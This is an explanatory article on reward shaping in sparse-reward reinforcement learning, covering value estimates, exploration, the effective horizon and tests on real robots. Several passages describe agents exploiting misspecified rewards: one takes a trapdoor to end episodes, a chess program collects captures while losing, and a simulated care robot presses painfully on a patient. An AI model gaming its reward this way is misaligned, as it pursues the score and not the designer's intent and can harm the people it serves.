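# Reward shaping in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: when it is needed, when it is not, and why designers shape anyway

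## Sparse rewards and what shaping adds to them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a rule that the task's designer writes. In many tasks the obvious reward is sparse, meaning that it has the same value at almost every step and differs only on success or failure. Reward shaping means adding further reward along the way so that the agent learns the task sooner. This is risky because the agent learns to collect all the reward it can, including the part the designer added only as a hint.

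### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves it to a next state s′, and it receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to an ending.

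The agent's score for an episode is the return, the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while all rewards count equally, no matter when they come, when γ = 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because both the environment and the policy may be random.

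Most learning algorithms work by estimating how much return lies ahead. The value V of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The value Q of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the standard definitions, which in the notation above are:

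V^π(s) = E_π[G | the agent starts in s]

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[G | the agent starts in s and takes a]

A star marks the values under an optimal policy. Q\*(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′), and V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over the available actions. An agent with the correct Q\* needs no planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q\* in each state.

For example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and can move left or right. If it moves left from cell 0, it hits a wall and stays there. When it reaches the goal, cell 5, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route takes five moves. The reward arrives on the fifth, four steps after the first, so the return is 0.9^4 ≈ 0.656.

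| Cell | Q\* of moving right (equal to V\*) | Q\* of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

Moving right has the higher value in every cell, and the gap between the two values is the return lost by moving left once. From cell 1, a step left wastes two moves (one out, one back), which multiplies the return by 0.81. Every number in the table comes from a single reward of 1, received on entering cell 5.

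### Which behaviour a sparse reward makes optimal

With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an agent that arrives after n moves earns γ^(n−1). If γ < 1, it earns more by arriving sooner, but even a late arrival earns more than none. The discount factor also determines how much risk of failure is worth accepting to save a step, which designers may not have in mind when they choose it. At γ = 0.9, one extra step multiplies the return by 0.9, and so does a 10% risk of never arriving. A certain six-move route therefore has the same expected return as a five-move route that fails 10% of the time. At γ = 0.99, saving a step justifies only a 1% risk. At γ = 1, speed has no effect on the return, so an agent that wanders but eventually reaches the goal is already optimal, whether it takes five moves or five thousand.

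The other common form is −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of moves, −5 for the direct route, and the best policy is the one with the fewest expected moves. This reward is still sparse, even though it is never zero, because the agent receives −1 whether it steps towards the goal or away from it, so it cannot tell the two apart from the immediate reward.

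In the corridor, the two forms of reward define the same task. At γ = 0.9, the return under −1 per step is always nine times the return under 1-at-the-goal, minus ten. The direct route has a return of 9 × 0.656 − 10 = −4.10, and never arriving has a return of −10. This fixed rescaling cannot change which of two policies scores higher, even when outcomes are random.

That agreement depends on the goal being the only way to end the episode. If a trapdoor that also ends the episode replaces the wall to the left of cell 0, the two rewards favor different policies. With a reward of 1 at the goal, taking the trapdoor returns 0, which is worse than the 0.656 for reaching the goal. With −1 per step, the trapdoor returns −1, which is better than the −4.10 for reaching the goal, so the optimal agent takes the trapdoor immediately. The designer wanted the agent to reach the goal quickly, but this reward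 favors ending the episode quickly by any means.

The usual fix is to add a reward for reaching the goal. Ibrahim and colleagues' gridworld example gives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. In the corridor, these rewards make the direct route worth 3.12, which is better than taking the trapdoor. But the goal reward has to be large enough for the distance. If the goal is nine moves away instead of five, discounting shrinks the 10 so much that the trapdoor is again the better option.

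Some sparse rewards mark failure. For a cart that balances a pole, the designer can set the reward to −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. With discounting, a later fall lowers the return less than an early one.

### The task metric and the training reward

So far, the same number has been used to train the agent and to judge the result, but the two uses can have different numbers. The training reward is whatever the agent learns from, and the task metric is what the designer uses to judge the trained agent.

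Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, keep the two apart in their notation. Their metric M assigns a number to a whole run of behaviour, while a reward function scores one step at a time. Their test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward of 1 for each such step reproduces the metric exactly. (Not every metric can be rewritten as a step-by-step reward like this, as Booth and colleagues point out.)

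An earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, on a version of the task that runs on without a time limit, found a different reward that worked best:

| Agent's condition | Reward that matches the metric | Best reward in the earlier search |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The small gap between −0.05 and −0.01 rewards drinking, which is not part of the metric. This gap makes the reward dense, meaning that it varies at most steps and so separates better from worse behaviour before the agent has achieved anything. The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 has no counterpart in the metric either.

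The distinction matters most when designers compare rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods in which language models write reward functions, describes one round of such a method on a simulated robot arm that must press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and a separate policy trained on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst never did. Only the success rate could show this difference, because the rewards were on different scales and a high return under one of them did not indicate whether the policy pressed the button.

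The same study describes a trade-off in reward design. A flag that records only whether the robot completed the task may closely match what the designer intended but be very hard to learn from. Adding terms to guide learning may make the reward easy to optimise, but it may then differ slightly, or badly, from that intent.

In most applications, the discount factor γ also belongs on the training side of this line. A designer who wants a robot to reach the door rarely believes that arriving one step later is exactly 10% worse, as a γ of 0.9 would imply. Booth and colleagues treat γ as a setting of the learning algorithm because practitioners usually choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon.

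### Shaping

Shaping adds a second reward function F to the task reward R, and the agent trains on the sum:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

The purpose of shaping is to learn the same task faster. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the added reward as a way of passing prior knowledge to an otherwise ordinary learning system. In the corridor, suppose F adds 0.1 for every move that takes the agent one cell to the right. In cell 0, the task reward is 0 for both actions. With F added, moving right gives 0.1 and moving left gives 0, so the agent has a signal to learn from at its first step, before it has ever seen the goal. The reward now includes the designer's knowledge that the goal lies to the right. The task metric is unchanged because the designer still wants the agent in cell 5.

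Writers disagree about whether shaping must, by definition, leave the optimal policy unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues include that condition in their account of the term. Laud and DeJong say only that the change in reward "need not alter the optimal policy", and Booth and colleagues regard hand-designed shaping as likely to alter it. It is more practical to use the looser definition, which identifies shaping by its purpose, and then check whether the added reward changes the optimal policy. Only a restricted family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, is guaranteed in general to preserve that policy, and a definition limited to that family would exclude much of what practitioners call shaping.

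Shaping also differs in purpose from other reward terms that look just like it. Designers often subtract a penalty for energy use or jerky motion. If they really want a robot that uses less energy, the penalty belongs to R, and they should also count it when they judge the trained robot.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stand still for free, and each move gives a reward of −0.2. The discounted penalties for five moves total 0.82, more than the 0.656 that the goal brings, so the optimal policy is to stay in cell 0 forever. Whether that is the right behavior depends on why the 0.2 is there, which only the designer knows. If it is the true value of the battery charge each move uses, the agent is right to stay. If the designer added it to hurry the agent along, the penalty has stopped the agent from attempting the task at all.

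The opposite mistake is to leave out a term that belongs to the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward. At one point, though, it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A penalty on force would have corrected the definition of the task, so it would not have counted as shaping.

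### Where the word comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe they could reward, but none came. So they began rewarding anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first even looking at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box.

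Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s for much the same reason, since a robot that has to succeed by chance may wait as long as Skinner did. Dorigo and Colombetti used shaping to convey a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) worked with a group of mobile robots that had to learn to collect pucks and bring them home. The simplest reward function rewarded a robot only for dropping a puck in the home area. A second also rewarded events such as picking up a puck. A third added "progress estimators", one of which rewarded a robot carrying a puck for moving closer to home and penalized it for moving away.

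Laud and DeJong report that successive levels of shaping gave better performance at the end of a fixed training time. The robots on the plain reward also ran a different learning algorithm, which makes their results hard to compare with the others. The two richer rewards shared an algorithm, so comparing them is a cleaner test of what the progress estimators added.

The meaning of "shaping" changed between Skinner's work and reinforcement learning. Skinner kept changing what earned a reward, until the pigeon had to perform the target behavior itself to get one. In reinforcement learning, F is more often added to the reward unchanged throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting it long after it has served its purpose.

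### Saying what, not how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give well-known advice against all this in the field's standard textbook. Booth and colleagues quote them as saying that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, for example, capturing pieces usually helps a player to win, and a designer could easily reward a program for each capture. But a program that earns enough reward from captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

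Sutton and Barto do not fully follow the advice, as Booth and colleagues note in a footnote. Their textbook includes an agent, Dyna-Q+, that learns a model of its environment and practises on experience simulated by that model. During this practice, it replaces the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in the real environment. The bonus for an action grows until the agent tries it again, which helps when the environment changes. In a maze where a shortcut opened partway through the run, Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, while the version without the bonus never did.

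The bonus is a "how", because nobody wants the agent to try old actions for their own sake. It enters only the simulated practice and leaves the reward from the maze unchanged. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the agent chooses its real actions using values that include the bonus.

Booth and colleagues observe that designers seldom follow the advice in practice because sparse signals can be hard to learn from. The difficulty depends on the learning algorithm and on how often the agent reaches the goal before it has learned anything.

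## What a learning algorithm needs from a sparse reward

When the only reward is at the goal, an agent must first reach the goal at least once with no reward to guide it, which is the problem of exploration. It must then work out which of its earlier actions helped, which is the problem of credit assignment. Either problem can be hard when the other is easy, and a method that improves credit assignment may not help with exploration.

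### Reaching the goal by chance

Suppose the agent in the six-cell corridor knows nothing and moves left or right at random. It needs two steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 1, because half of its moves from cell 0 hit the wall. It needs four steps on average to get from cell 1 to cell 2, because half the time it first falls back to cell 0. Each further cell takes two more steps than the one before, so reaching the goal takes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 steps on average. If the goal is n moves away, the average is n(n + 1).

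If any move to the left instead sends the agent all the way back to cell 0, it needs n correct moves in a row to reach the goal. The average number of moves becomes 2^(n+1) − 2. Each extra cell slightly more than doubles this average, because the agent has to reach the cell before it and then guess right, and half the time it guesses wrong and starts again.

| Moves to the goal | Average steps, plain corridor | Average steps, corridor with resets |
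|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 62 |
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 |

The second corridor is hard because of what happens after a mistake, not because its reward is sparse. Both corridors have the same reward function, and the direct route has the same length and return in each.

Resets can also help. If the plain corridor extended forever to the left, a random walk would take infinitely long on average to reach the goal, because some walks wander very far the wrong way. Sending the agent back to the start every so often would make the average finite.

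### Carrying the value back

Reaching the goal once does not teach the agent the route. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, keeps an estimate of Q for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, the correction can simply replace the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

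The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. On its first pass through the plain corridor, only the last move produces a reward, so only the estimate for moving right from cell 4 changes, from 0 to 1. On the second pass, the agent again moves at random until it steps from cell 3 into cell 4. Because moving right from cell 4 now has an estimate of 1, the estimate for that step becomes 0.9. Each further pass gives a nonzero estimate to the move right from one cell further back.

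| Pass | Cells where the agent knows to move right afterwards | Average steps in this pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 6 |

The agent spends 80 steps on average before it always takes the direct route, and only the first 30 go on finding the goal.

Multi-step returns shorten this process. The algorithm adds up several rewards before it uses an estimate, instead of adding one reward to the next state's estimate. With three steps, the target is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a′). If the agent walks straight to the goal, the value moves back three cells per pass, and two passes cover the corridor instead of five. At the extreme, the algorithm uses the return of the whole episode and needs no estimate.

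Longer returns are noisier because they include whatever the agent happened to do next. Suppose the agent in cell 3 once steps left and then walks straight to the goal, which takes four moves and returns 0.729. Another time it steps right but moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, reaching the goal after six moves with a return of 0.590. Comparing whole returns wrongly makes stepping left look better. The one-step rule avoids this error, but only after the agent has learned the value of cell 4.

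Another remedy is to store the first successful episode and replay its updates in reverse order, starting from the goal. In either corridor, this gives every move to the right its correct value at once. In the plain corridor with the goal 20 moves away, one-step Q-learning needs about 3,270 steps on average before it always takes the direct route. Replay cuts that to the 420 it takes to find the goal. In the corridor with resets, replay cuts the average from 4.2 million steps to 2.1 million, which the agent still needs to find the goal by blind search.

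### Goal rewards, step costs and initial values

A reward of 1 at the goal and a reward of −1 per step define the same task in the corridor, but they can make Q-learning search very differently. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, analysed the Q-learning agent described above, which starts with every estimate at 0 and always takes the action with the highest estimate. With a reward of 1 at the goal, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. The estimates therefore hold no record of what the agent has tried, so it moves at random, and the average length of the search can grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig points out that replay doesn't help at this stage, because it changes none of the estimates until the agent has reached the goal.

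With a reward of −1 per step, the first update lowers the estimate for the chosen action to −1. Untried actions in the same state still have an estimate of 0, so the agent prefers one of them on its next visit. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that, with this reward, the number of steps to the goal grows no faster than N³ in a deterministic environment with N states and no dead ends.

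The effect is large in the corridor with resets. Each step lowers the total of all the estimates by about 1, and no estimate can fall below minus the number of moves in the shortest route to the goal from that state and action. With the goal 20 moves away, those numbers add up to 630 over all states and actions. The agent therefore reaches the goal within about 650 steps however it breaks ties, compared with an average of 2.1 million for a random walk.

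The step cost works only because the estimates start at 0, which is higher than any return the agent can get at −1 per step. Trying an action therefore lowers its estimate and pushes the agent towards something new. Under the goal reward, 0 is the lowest possible return, so starting there gives no such push. Koenig shows that starting the estimates at 1 fixes this. Each update then multiplies an estimate by γ instead of subtracting 1, and with the same tie-breaking the agent makes exactly the same moves as under the step cost until it reaches the goal. Neither the step cost nor the higher starting estimate gives the agent any information about where the goal is.

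This result may not hold where outcomes are random, because a few unlucky tries can push the estimate for a good action below the others, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate may never try it again. The bound also depends on the number of states rather than the distance to the goal, so a game with ten million states could in principle take on the order of 10²¹ steps. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on this growth in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe an environment where each state has one action that leads forward and, for each earlier state, one that leads back to it. The agent can end up trying all the backward actions first. In some other environments, learning a map of the explored part reduces the worst case from cubic to quadratic growth.

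### The effective horizon

Most deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables, does not explore this systematically. Two standard algorithms, DQN (a neural-network form of Q-learning) and PPO (which adjusts the policy directly), rely on random variation in their actions to find rewards. In the worst case this takes exponentially long, yet both learn many games well.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to explain when random exploration is enough. Their measure comes from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It works in deterministic environments with A actions and episodes of T steps, and it settles the agent's actions one step at a time:

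1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes. In each one, repeat the actions already settled, play the sequence, and then act at random until the end.
3. Average the m returns for each sequence, counting rewards from the current step onward.
4. Settle the current step on the first action of the sequence with the highest average. Move to the next step and repeat.

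In the plain corridor with five-step episodes, only the direct route succeeds. With k = 1, GORP first compares moving left with moving right from cell 0. Episodes that begin with a move left can't reach the goal in time, so their average return is 0. After a move right, random play succeeds with probability 1/16. Over 40 such episodes, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, and one success is enough for GORP to choose moving right. It then repeats the comparison from cell 1, where random play is more likely to reach the goal.

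The cost is easy to count. GORP settles T steps, tests A^k sequences at each, runs m episodes per sequence and spends T steps on each episode, for a total of T²A^k m. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A(m), the total is also T²A^(k + log_A m). Looking one step further ahead therefore costs as much as running A times as many episodes. Let m_k be the smallest number of episodes with which GORP has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy when it looks k steps ahead. The effective horizon is the cheapest combination:

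H = min over k of [k + log_A(m_k)]

With the best choice of k and m, the algorithm takes T²A^H total steps. In the worst case, any algorithm needs about T·A^T/2 steps, which is exponential in the episode length T. A task is therefore much easier than the worst case when H is much smaller than T.

Laidlaw and colleagues analyze three kinds of reward. The figures below are for a task with ten steps and two actions at each step, one of them correct.

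| Reward | Average return of random play after a correct first action | After a wrong first action | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end if all ten actions were correct | 0.002 | 0 | about 10 |
| 1 for each correct action until the first mistake | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same total, paid at the end | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

When only one action sequence is rewarded, GORP needs hundreds of episodes to distinguish between the two possible first actions, and it does no better than exhaustive search. When each correct action is rewarded, one episode per action is enough, and GORP finishes in 200 steps. Delaying all that reward until the last step does not change this result, because GORP compares total returns, which stay the same.

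Like the reward for a single sequence, the delayed reward gives no feedback until the episode ends, but it is as easy to learn from as the dense reward. The difficulty depends on how clearly the average result of random play separates a good action from a bad one. Even a reward for success alone, with no graded score, is easy to learn from if random play often succeeds after a good action and seldom after a bad one.

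This result depends on learning from whole returns. One-step Q-learning would still need ten passes to carry the delayed reward back to the first action. The effective horizon mostly measures how hard it is to find and recognise a good action by random play, and it reflects little of the delay that a particular update rule adds.

In real games, a small separation can be enough. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road by moving up, moving down or waiting. In the hardest state of the first 50 steps, random play scores 0.136 on average after moving up and 0.118 after waiting. That gap keeps the effective horizon below 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this version in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives an upper limit of more than 10²⁵.

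### Tests on 155 environments

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built full tables of the states, actions and rewards of 155 deterministic environments. These were shortened Atari games, levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves around a small grid to reach a goal. The largest have tens of millions of states. The researchers used the tables to compute the random policy's Q exactly and check whether taking the action with the highest Q in every state is already optimal. They also trained PPO on each environment for five million steps.

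| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under the random policy's Q is always optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

The property holds in 104 of the 155 environments, which is surprising given how badly a random policy plays. PPO succeeded in 77% of those environments and 29% of the rest.

The 24 failures are understandable because the property requires only that the better action have the higher average, however small the margin. A task with one rewarded sequence has the property, but the margin is far too small to detect by sampling. The effective horizon takes the margin into account through m_k. It also explains many of the 15 successes in the bottom row, where a few steps of lookahead make up for the random policy's misleading values.

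Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the number of steps it needed and the number predicted from the effective horizon was 0.81. For DQN it was 0.74. The steps PPO needed and the steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count did. The worst-case formula had a correlation of only 0.24 for PPO. The next-best measure after the effective horizon, which counts only the reward within a fixed number of steps, had a correlation of 0.69, but its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 100,000, compared with 31 for the effective horizon.

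These tests used shortened games. The researchers also ran GORP on seven full-length Atari games, where they could not compute the effective horizon. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others.

The evidence on shaping is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues used potential-based shaping to make 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks, then tested whether the effective horizon predicts how much shaping changes the number of steps needed. They conclude that it predicts this accurately, but the correlations between predicted and actual change were only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the measure that ignores later reward had a correlation of 0.70.

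The effective horizon's predictions of how shaping would change the number of steps were off by a median factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Three older measures do not depend on the reward, so they always predict that shaping changes nothing, yet they were off by median factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. Shaping therefore typically changed the number of steps by less than a factor of two in either direction, while the effective horizon tended to predict much bigger effects. It ranks tasks by difficulty well but predicts poorly how many steps a given shaping reward will save.

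The starting policy matters as well as the reward. GORP can finish its episodes with any policy instead of random play, and a better policy makes good actions easier to recognise. In 82 of the environments, the researchers started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar tasks. The change predicted from the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual change.

### Random outcomes and neural networks

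GORP settles on a fixed list of actions, which works only if the same actions always lead to the same states. In a follow-up, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to environments with random outcomes. They start from the random policy's Q and improve it by k − 1 rounds of the Q-learning update, applied to every state at once. They then look at the gap Δ_k, the smallest difference in any state between the best action's value and the next best. When rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, the new measure is:

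H̄ = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)]

The square is there because telling two noisy averages apart takes four times as many samples when the gap between them halves.

The follow-up replaces GORP with SQIRL. It collects episodes by acting at random from the current step on, trains a neural network to predict their returns, and improves the predictions with a few rounds of updates before fixing the policy for that step. Because the network generalises from the states it was trained on to similar ones, the agent does not have to return to exactly the same state to learn about it.

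The researchers added randomness to the 155 environments by giving the agent's previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of those where both failed. Since SQIRL explores only by random play, this supports the view that PPO and DQN mostly succeed where random play already separates good actions from bad. The other 15% show that PPO and DQN can sometimes learn in ways SQIRL cannot.

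A designer with a new task can seldom calculate the effective horizon, because the exact calculation needs a complete table of the environment. It is much easier to run the untrained policy and measure its goal-hit rate, which is how often it reaches the goal in a given number of steps. This rate is a rough estimate of p, the chance that random play reaches the goal after a good action. When the only reward is at the goal, GORP needs on the order of 1/p episodes to recognise that action.

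## Testing whether the sparse reward is enough

A designer can measure the goal-hit rate before training anything. Counting successes over 20,000 steps takes at most about 35 minutes on a robot that acts ten or more times a second, plus the time for resets, and much less in simulation. The full test has four steps:

1. Write the success test, a rule that decides whether the agent has completed the task. Check that the agent cannot pass it by accident, for example by sweeping an arm through the target at full speed.
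2. Run the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and count the successes. Repeat this with a few random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes every random choice in a run) and take the average.
3. Repeat the count with shorter and longer time limits, and keep the limit that gives the most successes.
4. Train on the sparse reward alone with several seeds, and judge the trained policies by the task metric.

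The last step is worth doing even if the designer expects to shape the reward, because without this baseline nobody can tell whether shaping helped.

The case for running this test rests mainly on experiments by Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They give the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, and call this the minimum-time version of a task.

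### Three versions of a reaching task

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that must move its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The target's position is random, and the hard version of the task has a smaller target. Vasan and colleagues set up the task in three ways:

| Version | Reward at each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
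| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

They trained 30 agents on each version, using the same settings throughout. The algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random.

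Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, where results also varied most between runs. A designer who looked only at the learning curves would have picked the guiding reward.

The final policies ranked differently. The researchers ran each one for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps and measured how long it took to reach the target and how long it stayed there. The minimum-time policies arrived about three times faster than the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer, which added more than 500 points of reward.

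Vasan and colleagues then scored the minimum-time policies by the guiding reward. These policies did about as well as the guided ones on the easy task. On the hard task they did better, so the guided agents had not found the best policy for the reward they were trained on. That reward may well favour the right behaviour, since an agent that arrives sooner collects more 1s, but SAC did not learn that behaviour from it in the time available.

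Most of the minimum-time version's advantage must come from something other than dropping the distance term. The cleanest test of that term is to compare the guiding and contact versions, which have the same episodes and differ only in the reward outside the target. Scored by the contact reward, the contact policies were equal to the guided ones or only slightly better. The most likely cause of the remaining advantage is the rule for ending an episode, which the minimum-time version also changed.

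That rule requires the fingertip to be almost still, so the agent has to learn to stop, which would explain why it stays in the target. The other two kinds of agent often failed the minimum-time task because they could not slow down enough. The rule also starts a new reach after every success, so an agent that needs 50 steps per reach practises 20 reaches in 1,000 steps, while an agent in a fixed-length episode makes one reach and then stays in the target. This extra practice may explain some of the difference in speed, although nobody has separated its effect from that of having to stop.

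*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) independently compared sparse and dense rewards for an agent that learns to bring a crystal to a target orientation. The sparse reward gave −1 per step and +100 at the target. The dense version replaced the −1 with a reward based on the direction and size of each move. Over five runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final performance. The Reacher study also found slower learning with sparse rewards, but it found that they led to better policies.

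### Why the time limit changes the hit rate

In the minimum-time version, the task continues after a timeout. The target stays where it is, the arm moves to a new starting position, and the step count continues. If each reset takes as long as 20 steps, an agent that times out three times at 100 steps and then succeeds in 25 has a return of −385. The designer can therefore tune the time limit, like a learning rate, without changing what counts as success. In the guiding and contact versions, the episode length is part of the task because longer episodes give the agent more time to collect reward in the target.

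A longer limit gives each attempt more time to succeed, but it also leaves the agent stuck for longer when an attempt has gone wrong. Consider the corridor that extends forever to the left, with the goal five moves to the right of the start and an agent that moves at random:

| Time limit (steps) | Attempts that reach the goal | Successes per 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 125 |
| 21 | 29% | 309 |
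| 100 | 62% | 212 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 77 |

With a limit of 1,000 steps per attempt, most attempts succeed, but the failures use so many steps that the agent reaches the goal only a quarter as often as with a limit of 21. The designer should therefore compare successes per step, not the percentage of attempts that succeed.

These figures assume resets take no time. If each reset after a timeout takes as long as 20 steps, the 100-step limit gives 188 successes in the time it takes to run 20,000 steps, and the 21-step limit gives 175. On a real robot, where resets are slow, the best limit is longer than in simulation.

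Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy succeeded at a range of time limits on Reacher and on Ball-in-Cup, in which a simulated cup has to catch a ball on a string. They then trained SAC 30 times at each of several limits. SAC learned better at the limits where the untrained policy had succeeded more often. The agents collected 20,000 steps of experience before their first update, so they first learned from the same kind of successes that had been counted.

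An easy mistake when changing the time limit is to let the learning algorithm record a timeout as the end of the task. With a reward of −1 per step, no penalties follow once the task ends, so a step that runs out the clock would get a value of −1, the same as a step that reaches the goal. The agent would then learn that waiting is as good as succeeding. The algorithm should instead keep estimating the return from the state where the clock ran out.

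The best limit may also change during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports training language-model agents with limits between 10 and 80 interactions. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the reward rose from about 17% at a limit of 10 to about 60% at 30, then levelled off. Its method keeps adjusting the limit to match the lengths of the agent's successful attempts. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that do research with search tools. It starts with a short limit and extends it as the policy improves, because extra steps early in training mostly prolonged attempts that were going to fail.

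### Ten successes in 20,000 steps

Vasan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from their simulations that SAC can learn a task if the untrained policy reaches the goal an average of 10 times in 20,000 steps. The reasoning depends on SAC's replay buffer, which here stores up to 100,000 recent steps. Each update learns from a random batch of 256 of them. Every stored step has a reward of −1, so the agent can learn where the penalties stop only from the steps that reach the goal.

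Ten successes in 20,000 steps is one step in 2,000. The chance that a batch contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)^256 ≈ 0.12,

or about one batch in eight. With one update every two steps, about 1,200 of the 10,000 updates in that period include a success. A full buffer at the same rate holds 50.

The same arithmetic shows how much the rule depends on the settings. With one success in 20,000 steps, only one batch in 79 would contain it. With 10 successes but batches of 64, one batch in 32 would contain a success. An algorithm such as PPO, which discards its experience after a few updates, cannot keep reusing an early success. The threshold of 10 therefore applies to SAC with roughly these settings, and a designer using another algorithm needs to find a different threshold.

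The count is also noisy. If the true average is 10, a single run of 20,000 steps will usually give a count between 5 and 16, which is why the second step of the test includes repeats.

### Four real robots

Vasan and colleagues next applied the rule to four robots that learned from camera images, with no earlier training. The success test usually counted pixels. For example, a small wheeled robot called Create succeeded when a green sticky note filled at least 20% of its camera image. They measured the hit rate in five runs per robot, then trained five agents on each robot.

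| Robot and goal | Time limit | Average successes in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 | 0.7 |
| | 6 s | 13.0 | | |
| | 30 s | 7.8 | | |
| UR5 arm: reach a red blob on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create: drive to a sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a palm-sized wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

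The robots learned all four tasks. The researchers put the learning time at two to three hours, although Vector needed 4.4 hours of experience alone. The hours of experience leave out resets and battery charging. For the Franka arm, the paper lists 1.1 hours, but 60,000 steps at 25 per second take 40 minutes.

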